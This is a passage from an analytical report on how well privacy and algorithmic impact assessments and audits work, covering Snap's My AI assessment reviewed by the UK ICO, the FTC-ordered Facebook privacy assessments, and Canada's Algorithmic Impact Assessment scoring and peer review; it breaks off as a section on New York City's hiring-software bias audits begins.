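Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, did face an outside enforcer, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Snap first considered adding a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched the chatbot My AI for paying subscribers on 27 February and released it to all British users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in Britain at the time. When someone writes to My AI, Snap sends the message to an OpenAI language model, along with earlier messages, the user's age group and, if the user allows it, their city. In the weeks before the general release, about 35% of the chatbot's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17.

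Snap dated its first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch, and revised it in April. In May the ICO asked informally for a copy. Snap declined, describing the assessment as a "live document", and the ICO formally demanded it on 19 May. The third version is dated the same day, and the fourth is dated the day of Snap's first reply.

These four versions rated the risks in a table, using single words, and gave no reasons for the ratings. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found failings under all four headings of Article 35. Snap submitted a fifth version on 22 November.

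| Required content | What the ICO found missing at first | What Snap added in the fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the data use | How Snap used data for advertising, how long it kept the data, and how much sensitive data it handled | The steps by which Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied the advertising) process a message, with retention periods and user numbers |
| Necessity and proportionality | How a chatbot differs from an ordinary search function | A discussion of whether people tell a chatbot more, including more sensitive things |
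| Risks | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, and teenagers' understanding of the technology | Seven risks, with reasons for each rating, and a separate analysis for users aged 13 to 17 |
| Measures | Extra protection for teenagers in the first two versions, and an explanation of internal policies | The expected effect of each measure, and the alternatives Snap had rejected |

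The most serious entry in the early versions rated the risk to teenagers as high even after Snap's protective measures, and marked it as "accepted". Taken literally, this meant that Snap had to consult the regulator before launching. Snap replied that its managers had concluded in February that the remaining risk was medium, but somebody had recorded this wrongly and the team had carried the error through three more versions without noticing. The ICO found some inconsistency in Snap's account but accepted it, partly because of a senior executive's signed witness statement.

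By Snap's own account, its staff revised the document three times in three months without correcting the most important line. That line was filled in, so someone checking only for completeness would not have caught the problem.

The early versions may make Snap's thinking look worse than it was. They linked to internal documents that, according to Snap, contained the detailed privacy and risk assessments. If so, part of the improvement in the fifth version came from writing down work Snap had already done. The decision also does not describe the qualifications of the people who wrote the versions, so the case is evidence about outside scrutiny but not about domain expertise.

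### What the regulator accepted and what changed in the app

In May 2024 the ICO ruled that the fifth version complied with the law. It based this ruling on the depth of the analysis and deliberately took no position on several of Snap's conclusions. One was that people are likely, if anything, to be more tentative with My AI than with an ordinary search service. This seems doubtful for a product that Snap called an "AI best friend" in an internal document, and the ICO already had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information with it. The ICO also did not examine whether Snap had a valid legal basis for using the data or kept it for too long.

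Covering the required topics with one-word ratings was not enough for the ICO. It checked that Snap had given reasons but did not test whether they were correct. A company could meet this standard with a careful argument for a false conclusion, as long as the argument was not plainly unreasonable.

The product also changed. The notice users see when they first open My AI once told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. Snap moved this instruction to a support page without explaining why in its assessments. In December 2023 it introduced a new notice, which it expected to discourage people from sharing such information. The new notice also tells teenagers to speak to an adult if they are unsure about an answer. By February 2024 parents could switch My AI off on a teenager's account, whereas the fifth assessment had only described a way for them to see whether their child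 was using it.

Other protections in the fifth version predated the provisional findings. Snap had told the regulator in July 2023 that it passed the user's age group to OpenAI, and in November it cited this as one of the measures that protected teenagers.

The timing makes it likely that the investigation prompted the new notice. Snap had a strong reason to act, since the order the ICO proposed would have stopped it from using British users' data for My AI until the ICO approved a new assessment. The polluting plants in Gujarat also responded most where their regulator was likely to close them. The parental switch is harder to attribute to the investigation, because Snap may have planned it anyway.

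None of this shows that teenagers became safer, because the decision contains no figures on how often they shared sensitive information or received harmful answers before and after the changes. Snap had kept a daily log of problems with the chatbot's responses from April to June 2023, so it could probably have made at least a rough comparison. The chatbot stayed available throughout because the ICO never issued the order. The ICO (2024) nevertheless called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and said it would continue to monitor My AI.

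### The quality of ordinary assessments

US-VISIT, the passport and My AI are well documented because they attracted attention, but much less is known about ordinary assessments. Iwaya and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 45 studies of privacy assessments in practice, only four of them quantitative. They concluded that there was still too little evidence to tell whether the assessments work.

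More recent research mostly concerns how people write privacy impact assessments. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Few followed an established method, and some felt that organisations neglected the interests of the people whose data they used. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and from referrals, so they may not be typical. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 90% of respondents worked from a text template, most often one their own organisation had developed.

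Neither study graded the privacy impact assessments themselves. Organisations rarely publish them, as Hansen and colleagues point out, so they are hard to grade. A convincing study would need a random sample of assessments, including confidential ones, and independent experts to reassess the same projects without seeing the originals. The researchers could then count the serious risks that the original assessors missed, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

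EU regulators have found it hard to establish even whether the documents exist. In July 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, reported that few of them had finished an assessment, based on replies from 40 data protection officers, according to Agence Europe's *Few EU bodies have finalised a data protection impact assessment*. The supervisor repeated the survey in 2024, partly because institutions had rarely consulted it about high remaining risks, according to García Sánchez (2024) in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*. The low number of consultations could mean that the institutions had reduced their risks, or that they tended to rate the remaining risk just below the level that requires consultation, as Gujarat's auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit.

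The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has now proposed a common form. *One template to rule them all* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Reed Smith, calls it the first harmonised template under the regulation. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has separate headings for the data, the purposes and any secondary uses, which should help a regulator spot a company that leaves out advertising, for example. The regulator would still need someone who knows how people use chatbots, and preferably some of the conversations, to judge a claim like Snap's about how cautious people are with a chatbot.

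## The privacy assessments that US regulators ordered for Facebook

Snap wrote its own assessments, and the British regulator read them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered some companies to hire an outside firm to judge how they protect personal data. The FTC has issued two such orders for Facebook, now Meta. The first order set a minimum level of expertise for the assessor, so it offers some evidence of what such a rule achieves.

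### The 2012 order

In July 2012 the FTC settled a case against Facebook with an order that banned the company from misrepresenting how it protects users' data. The FTC (2012) explained in a letter to a member of the public that it had no power to fine Facebook for the original conduct, but that Facebook could face penalties for breaking the order.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) also required a comprehensive privacy programme. Facebook had to put someone in charge of it and identify foreseeable risks that someone would collect, use or disclose users' data without authorisation. It then had to set up reasonable controls of its own choosing, test them, choose service providers that could protect the data, and adjust the programme when circumstances changed.

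An outside assessor had to report on the first six months and then report every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, but a senior FTC official had to approve the choice. The assessor had to be independent, have at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection, and use procedures generally accepted in the profession.

Each report had to list the controls, explain why they suited Facebook's size and the sensitivity of its data, and explain how they met the order's requirements. The assessor also had to certify that the controls had worked well enough throughout the reporting period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. The order made no provision for a report finding that the controls had fallen short. Facebook sent the first report to the FTC but had to provide later ones only on request.

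### Nine assertions and 61 controls

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments. In a letter about the assessment for 2013 to 2015, Facebook (2015) told the FTC that nine "assertions" defined its privacy programme and that 61 controls supported them. An assertion is a general statement by management about the programme, for example that the company assesses privacy risks. The controls are meant to make the assertions true.

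PwC's reports describe the assertions, the controls, and PwC's tests and their results. In 2015, for example, Facebook added a control for the privacy risks of buying other companies. PwC tested whether Facebook followed its process for assessing those risks, and whether the privacy controls worked at the acquired companies where Facebook had applied them. The public copies are so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot tell how demanding most of the tests were.

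PwC's assessments left out affiliates that operated independently, because the order required a privacy programme only for Facebook itself. FTC staff asked about this in June 2015 and again in June 2017. PwC addressed its 2015 answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the answer to the FTC. In Gujarat a similar relationship led auditors to file false reports, but there is no public evidence that PwC knowingly reported anything untrue.

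### Cambridge Analytica

In its next report, covering 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The American privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy a year later, after the public learned that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica held data on 87 million Facebook users.

According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" gathered the data in 2014, before the assessment period, when Facebook still allowed apps to do this. Facebook changed its rules later that year. In late 2015, well within the period, it discovered that the app's developer had broken its rules by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica. PwC signed its report more than a year later, on 12 April 2017.

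PwC therefore could not have prevented the collection through this assessment. Even an assessor working in 2014 might not have objected if the test was whether Facebook followed its own rules, because those rules permitted the collection. The assessor would have had to judge whether the rules adequately protected users.

Missing the sale is harder to excuse. 9to5Mac, reporting on a *Wall Street Journal* article, says it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica or was required to. The 2012 order did not explicitly require Facebook to volunteer such facts to the assessor, but it did require Facebook to reconsider its programme after any event that might seriously affect the programme. An assessor checking that requirement could have asked for a list of known data misuse over the past two years, and an honest answer would have included the sale. The redactions hide whether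 PwC asked.

The FTC also had a chance to ask. Its staff had the 2017 report by 1 June and wrote to Facebook about the report's scope, but in its reply, Facebook mentioned only questions about acquired companies.

### Attestation and audit

Megan Gray, a fellow at a Stanford law centre who had previously worked at the FTC, argues in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that these assessments were far weaker than the public had been led to believe. FTC officials had called them "audits", and one had said the agency did not want an auditor who would just rubber-stamp a company's procedures.

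Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, chose a form of audit called an attestation, in which management makes statements about its own programme and the assessor looks for evidence that supports them. Gray warns that this can become circular if the assessor certifies that a programme is reasonable because management says it is. In its first Facebook report, PwC stated that management had developed the "company-specific criteria" on which the programme was based.

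One of the experts Gray quotes uses passwords to explain how an assessment differs from an audit. An assessment would check that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an audit would try to set up access with a weak one. Another expert, discussing a similar security certificate, compares it to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. ISO/IEC 42001 has a related weakness, since a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

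Gray also lists apparent omissions from the reports. They do not appear to map how personal data moves through the company and out to others, which is usually central to a privacy audit. Without such a map, an assessor can hardly tell whether data has gone where it should not. The reports also do not seem to test whether users understood what they had agreed to, or to discuss known violations. Google's first assessment covered a period when the FTC was examining how Google had treated users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version does not mention the case.

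The most serious objection to this method is that an assessor who tests only management's assertions will rarely find a problem that management has overlooked, because management will not have written an assertion about it. According to Gray, the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to explain properly, and seldom from deliberate wrongdoing.

Gray called the paper a work in progress. Gray also worked from redacted documents, so some of the missing analysis may be in the redacted pages. For example, Gray could not see how the assessments dealt with acquisitions, but the correspondence with the FTC shows that PwC tested at least part of this.

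### Whether PwC did what the order asked

In PwC's defense, the order asked for an "assessment" by generally accepted procedures, and attestation is one of these. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes detailed privacy principles, but Gray acknowledges that the institute's rules only recommend using them. The FTC could also have rejected the assessor, demanded a better report or conducted its own investigation.

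The FTC's wording probably caused some of the vagueness too. Gray criticises Google's assessor for checking only seven points, such as whether Google had a written programme, staff to run it and a process for assessing risk. These points closely resemble the elements the FTC listed in Facebook's order. Using private assessors also suited the FTC's small budget. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this "on the cheap".

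This defence is stronger on procedure than on substance. The order required the assessor to explain why the controls suited Facebook, but Gray found that PwC mostly repeated the order's words before referring to management's criteria. Under the professional standard for attestations, the criteria also must not omit relevant factors that would change the conclusion. PwC therefore had grounds to question Facebook's list, even though the order did not require it to design a new one.

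The rule on expertise did little to encourage this. It required three years' work in privacy and data protection, which is general domain expertise. That work could include drafting privacy policies for a bank, and it did not have to involve learning how outside apps obtained data from Facebook. Even an assessor who knew how the apps did so would have started from Facebook's own list of 61 controls. The assessor could have judged whether those controls worked, but would have had to go beyond the list to identify a missing one.

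### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the first order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* lists three alleged violations. Two were misleading statements about users' control over their data and about what Facebook shared with others. The third was a failure to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had been assessing that programme. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

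The new terms took effect in April 2020 and are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the assessor Facebook selects | FTC | FTC, Justice Department and a committee of independent directors |
| Minimum experience | Three years in privacy and data protection | None stated |
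| Main evidence | Whatever generally accepted procedures allow | Not primarily management's statements; the assessor must explain why the evidence is sufficient |
| Conclusion | Certify that the controls work | Assess each part of the programme and identify gaps or weaknesses |
| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No explicit duty | All material facts |
| Later reports | To the FTC on request | Always to the FTC |

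The FTC could already veto an assessor under the 2012 order. The more important change to the assessor's independence is that Facebook's managers now need approval from the directors' committee to dismiss the assessor. The assessor also meets that committee every quarter, partly without management present.

Facebook must now send the assessor and the FTC a report within 30 days of confirming that an outside app or website has misused the data of 500 or more users. Under this rule, PwC would have learned of the sale to Cambridge Analytica soon after Facebook confirmed it.

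The FTC also defined part of the programme itself. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release and check that outside developers follow its rules. It still identifies its own risks and designs most of the safeguards, but the assessor now compares them with a much more detailed list that Facebook did not write alone.

A later case supports limiting reliance on management's statements. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Some of the lies concerned its investigation of app developers after Cambridge Analytica. The case was about deceiving users, so it does not show that Facebook misled PwC.

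### The assessments since 2020

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under the new order, covering six months from October 2020. Its report was more than 230 pages long. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that Protiviti had found the programme "appropriately comprehensive" and the key foundations in place, but had also identified gaps and weaknesses.

Facebook's privacy chief publicly described the findings in milder terms than Protiviti did. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) wrote of "opportunities for improvement", including stronger oversight by the privacy team and more use of automated safeguards, and called the recommendations normal for a young programme. Protiviti's own summary stated that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps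 and weaknesses*. The released copy hides even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the work was.

The FTC had the full report and used it in May 2023 to propose stricter terms, saying that the number of gaps and the seriousness of the worst ones posed "substantial risks to the public" (quoted in WSGR Data Advisor, *FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices*, 2023). According to Appel (2023), it also alleged that app developers had kept access to users' private data until mid-2020. The law firm ZwillGen describes a further claim that coding errors in the Messenger Kids app let children talk to contacts their parents had not approved. The alleged access by developers ended before Protiviti's review period began, so it provides little evidence about whether the new assessments work.

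Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023) reports that the FTC proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until an assessor had confirmed that its privacy programme was sound. This would give the assessor much more power, but also give Meta a stronger reason to look for a lenient one.

Meta disputes the FTC's allegations. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC had relied on the first report in a series when a newer one was due within months. In a mostly redacted filing, Meta (2024) argued that the 2023 assessment confirmed the programme's design and its continued growth. The FTC's attempt to change the order has since stalled over who has the authority to change it. In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that only the federal court has that authority, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC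 Settlement*.

The regulator has at least learned about weaknesses from the new assessments. The FTC had already dropped the three-year minimum, which suggests that the duty to look for gaps and the more detailed criteria mattered more than that qualification. But the evidence is thin, because the FTC changed many rules at once and a newly built programme would have had more faults to find. Protiviti's team may also have had more relevant expertise than the order required. There are no public figures on whether misuse of Facebook users' data has become less common.

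## Canada's algorithmic impact assessment

Canada's federal departments also assess their own systems, but an outside expert must review the riskier ones before launch. This rule is in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the office that sets management rules for federal departments. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. Low-scoring systems need no expert review, so Canada's system is close to a real-world test of what experts add to a questionnaire.

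### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers any system that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a work permit. The system doesn't have to use AI. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a set of hand-written rules counts if it replaces or assists human judgment, but a program that only applies an age limit fixed by regulation does not.

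About 97 federal institutions must comply. The tax agency is exempt under its own legislation, and so are national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems built or bought before April 2020 are exempt until a department significantly modifies them. The department normally decides whether a system is covered, so if it wrongly decides that one isn't, nobody fills in the questionnaire.

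The department completes the questionnaire for a covered system at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the final version. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### From answers to a score

The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to mitigate it. The answers about risk add up to the raw impact score.

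| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, public scrutiny, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, developer, who is accountable) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (the type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on people, how long they last, whether they are reversible) | 20 | 52 |
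| Data (personal information, security classification, sources) | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |

The mitigation score has a maximum of 77 points. Consultations contribute up to 10, and measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy up to 67. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which in practice means 62, can deduct 15% from its raw impact score. With fewer points it gets no deduction at all. If *R* is the raw score and *M* the mitigation score, the current score *S* is

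*S* = 0.85*R* if *M* ≥ 61.6, and *S* = *R* otherwise.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III (high) covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers 76% or higher.

Staff who do not know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score, which could understate risk. A department that has never looked into a possible harm scores the same as one that looked and found nothing. The instruction is prudent for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm.

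### The duties at each level

At every level, departments must test for bias, monitor the results, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. Other duties increase with the score. The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendment that the government adopted in June 2025, so the final wording may differ in detail.

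| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Explanation | General, published online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Also individual reasons for a refusal |
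| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Recurring, with technical content | Recurring, with technical content |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

Suppose a department wants to use software to sort and decide benefit claims. The system's raw score is 92, and its mitigation score is 61, one point short of the threshold for a deduction. The score therefore stays at 92, which is 54% of the maximum and puts the system at Level III.

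The department then reconsiders two answers. In a 2023 version of the questionnaire, a department got four points for stating that the stakes of the decisions were very high, and four more if the system made assessments that required judgment or discretion. If the current version gives the same points and a "no" scores zero, changing both answers to "no" lowers the raw score to 84, which is just under 50%, and the system drops to Level II. An honest team might answer either question yes or no.

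The department could also keep its risk answers unchanged and gain one more mitigation point, for example by consulting another group. The 15% deduction would then lower the score to 78.2, or 46%.

| Invented case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Current score | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims, first answers | 92 | 61 | 92 | 54% | III |
| Two risk answers changed | 84 | 61 | 84 | 50% | II |
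| One more mitigation point instead | 92 | 62 | 78.2 | 46% | II |
| Smaller system | 48 | 61 | 48 | 28% | II |
| Smaller system, one more mitigation point | 48 | 62 | 40.8 | 24% | I |

At Level II the software may reject claims without a human making the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. The expert review stays the same. For the smaller system in the last two rows, the extra point removes the expert review and the analysis of population groups.

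The prospect of lighter duties gives departments a reason to test their data and set up appeals processes, both of which make a system safer. But each department reports its own mitigation, and at Level I no outside expert has to check the report. A deduction that lowers a system to Level I can therefore remove the reviewer who would have noticed that the department did not deserve it.

### Who counts as an expert

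The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to have at least five years' relevant work experience, though the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company, or the department can use an advisory board chosen by the Secretariat.

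The guide calls for both technical knowledge, including machine learning, statistics and systems engineering, and ethical knowledge, including privacy, public policy and diversity. It recommends using several reviewers because one person will rarely have all of this, but one is enough at Levels II and III.

The guide describes peer review as scrutiny by experts in the relevant domain, but neither list includes the field in which the department will use the system. A department can choose a reviewer who also knows that field, but a statistician with an interest in ethics could review an immigration tool without ever having handled an immigration file. ISO's rules, by contrast, require AI auditors to have general knowledge of the client's sector. A reviewer who met the Canadian criteria but did not know health care might well have approved the American hospital algorithm.

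Reviewers check the questionnaire answers against the documents and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy, security and, where they can get access to it, the model itself. They do not have to reproduce the system's results. The government's *Complete the review checklist* asks, for instance, whether the documentation supports the department's responses. A reviewer can answer yes even if the department never considered the most serious harm, because there would be no response about it to check.

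The department under review chooses the reviewer, as in Gujarat's old pollution audits, but the results are more public in Canada. The department may also pay for the review. The guide treats payment and personal or institutional ties as possible conflicts of interest, which the reviewer has to disclose and the department has to assess. It recommends choosing a reviewer from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other. The final report should name the reviewers and separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The department writes a response, and the responsible assistant deputy minister considers the report and the response before the system goes live.

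The department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. Under the guide, a department that publishes only a summary should justify this on grounds such as security, privacy or intellectual property. It doesn't have to publish its own response to the review, and it can launch the system without accepting the recommendations if it gives reasons.

Departments worked without most of this guidance for years. They had no experience of running such reviews when the directive came out, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. Two of the university's professors, Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, wrote a report in 2020 on how to run them, and the government drew on it for its guide. The guide appeared in January 2025, almost five years after compliance became mandatory.

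Until recently, a department could also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of using the reviewers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed ending this option because a journal was unlikely to examine both the technical and ethical sides broadly enough.

### Sorting work-permit applications

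Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published several assessments. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two tools that sort work permit applications from people already in Canada, many of them recent graduates. IRCC wanted the tools to reduce a backlog and shorten waiting times that had grown during the pandemic.

The tools follow rules written by staff and use no machine learning. They separate routine applications from complex ones. For routine applications, they can approve the person's eligibility for the permit. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible to Canada, for example for security concerns, and makes the final decision. Complex applications go to an officer for both steps. The tools cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

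The points for each answer added up to a raw impact score of 52, which put the tools at Level II in the version of the questionnaire then in use.

| Source of the points | Points |
|---|---|
| Reasons for automation, public scrutiny and high stakes | 9 |
| Algorithm (secrecy, difficulty of explaining it) | 0 |
| Type of decision | 1 |
| The tools' role in the decision | 12 |
| How long the effects last and whether they are reversible | 3 |
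| Effects on rights, equality and privacy, health, finances and the environment | 5 |
| Data | 22 |
| **Total** | **52** |

The data questions contributed more than four times as many points as the five questions about harm. IRCC had answered all five with "little to no impact", worth one point each, but had also stated that the stakes of the decisions were very high. These answers are compatible if the tools only ever help people, which was IRCC's main argument. It reasoned that because the tools could approve but never refuse, they did not themselves cause negative impacts.

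That argument leaves out applicants the tools do not approve. Their applications take the slower route, and if the rules sent eligible applicants from one group down that route more often than those from other groups, that group would wait longer. An officer might also become more suspicious of an application that the tool had marked as complex. The department recognised this second risk. It trained officers not to let the sorting influence them and stated in the user manual that the categories did not indicate an applicant's risk.

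The department also monitored whether officers reached the same positive decisions as the tools, and concluded that this ensured the tools had introduced no bias. This check can reveal wrong approvals, but it would miss eligible people whom the tools had wrongly left in the slower queue unless someone also compared how often the tools passed over different groups.

The algorithm's score of zero is also odd. The department answered that the algorithm was not a trade secret and was easy to explain, but it refused to publish the rules, to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Only commercial secrecy would have raised the score, even though applicants can't read the rules in either case.

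There is little sign that the assessment changed the tools. Level II required IRCC to consult an expert (or publish in a journal), analyse the effects on different groups, notify applicants and explain refusals. IRCC wrote that the tools "will also undergo" the group analysis when the project was already in its implementation phase. In its account of the project, IRCC does not attribute any safeguard to the questionnaire. The most important safeguard is that an officer makes the final decision, which Level II does not require. The mitigation score of 35 was too low for a deduction, so it did not affect the level.

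The assessment gave the public information that would otherwise have been hard to get. An applicant or a lawyer can learn from it that the tools exist, what they may decide, which kinds of data they use, and that officers receive a spreadsheet with the results. This helps anyone who wants to challenge a refusal in court, even without access to the tools' rules.

### The published record

Departments publish their assessments on the Open Government Portal. The immigration department has posted at least seven since 2022, on subjects such as visitor records, emergency travel for Ukrainians, and facial recognition for passports. The border agency has published one for a smartphone app that uses facial recognition. A more recent assessment, GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), covers an assistant that helps staff handle civil servants'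 pay cases.

Some of these entries mention a peer review. Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT agency, reviewed the tool that sorts visitor records. The agency is outside the immigration department, as the guide recommends, and should know the technology, but it is part of the same government and does not specialize in immigration. The portal lists "Peer Review" as a keyword for the Ukrainian and passport facial recognition systems, but not for the work-permit tools. Departments choose their own keywords, so a missing keyword is weak evidence that a review is missing.

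A system can also use machine learning and still need no reviewer. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage a workload of claims gives a raw score of 30, which is Level I. The work-permit tools, which use only hand-written rules, scored higher because the questionnaire gives most of its points for data and impact. This is reasonable insofar as a simple rule can do as much damage as a complicated model. But a department may underestimate the impact of a machine-learning tool because it lacks the expertise that a reviewer would bring.

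Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the portal, because that requires a list of every system the directive covers. The government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled it from the impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The assessments alone were evidently not a full inventory, and were never meant to be, since much government AI, such as spam filters and research tools, is not used in administrative decisions. A registered system without an assessment may therefore be exempt, or its department may have ignored the directive.

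The government's own reviews suggest that compliance was a concern. After the third review, in 2023, the government tightened the rules to require departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before a system's launch (Government of Canada, *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2023). An assessment published after launch comes too late for the public to influence the system.

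The fourth review aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and sign a summary of how the system meets the directive, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. For the directive's first five years, then, the Secretariat received no routine reports from departments confirming that they followed it. The 2025 amendment strengthened the accountability of senior officials. However, signing a summary produces no new knowledge about the system, and the official who signs has an interest in launching it.

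The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, describes how the questionnaire's questions and scoring have changed over the years, and reports that the Secretariat's own team calls it a work in progress. Frequent revision is probably good for the tool, but it makes old and new scores hard to compare. As late as autumn 2024, the questionnaire had only 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

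The sharp threshold between Levels I and II would allow a better test of whether the reviewers reduce harm. Systems at 24% and 27% of the maximum should carry similar risks, but only those at 27% get an expert review. Researchers could compare the two groups on complaints, successful appeals and the number of times officials overrule the system, which the 2024 draft would require departments to record. They would first have to check whether scores cluster just below the threshold, as pollution readings did just below the legal limit in Gujarat. A cluster would suggest that departments had adjusted their answers to avoid review. The test would also need many more systems near the threshold than departments seem to have published so far. Systems above the threshold also get a group analysis, so its effect would be hard to separate from the expert's.

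### Useful habits and missing harms

Defenders of self-assessment can point to benefits that do not depend on the score. The people who run a programme know things about it that would take an outsider months to learn. The questionnaire makes them write down why they want to automate, whether they considered another solution and who might be affected, early enough to change the design. It also directs them to the department's lawyers, privacy officials and diversity specialists. A team that has done this several times may start asking these questions unprompted, and it accumulates records, as under ISO/IEC 42001. The privacy office at the US Department of Homeland Security seems to have developed such routines.

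The work-permit case modestly supports this view. The immigration department compared automation with the alternatives for the graduate programme, and lawyers, policy staff and data scientists reviewed the rules. The department may well have done all this without the questionnaire. Showing that these practices came from the assessment would require evidence of how the same teams worked before 2020.

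Critics object that the assessors decide what counts as an impact. People can suffer harms that the assessment form omits or that the department rates as negligible. The work-permit assessment also fits this criticism. The department treated refusal as the harm that mattered, so it could rate a tool that could only approve applications as nearly harmless and give little weight to the harm of a longer wait.

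The government seems to have noticed the same gap. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed asking whether people would suffer if the tool was *not* used on them, how a system affects those it wrongly includes or overlooks, and whether any variable might be a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. These questions would make it harder for an immigration department to ignore the slower queue. The hospital algorithm might still have passed, because its developer had used cost as a proxy for medical need rather than for a protected characteristic.

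Adding questions helps only with harms that somebody has already thought of. An expert reviewer may think of others, but the people affected often know about them first. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed a process for public agencies that included a public comment period and a further period in which people could challenge an assessment. Neither the 2023 version of Canada's directive nor the 2024 draft includes either period, though individuals can contest a decision about themselves, and the peer-review guide recommends involving affected groups "where possible". Public comment would be less useful for a tool like the work-permit triage, because applicants could describe how long they had waited but could not see the rules that had put them in the slower queue.

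## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that rely on hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit is closer to product testing than to process certification because the auditor examines the software's results, counting how many applicants of each sex and race it favours. But the audit consists largely of this one calculation, and unlike Canada's rules for riskier government systems, the law does not require the auditor to have any relevant expertise.

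### Covered tools and the yearly audit

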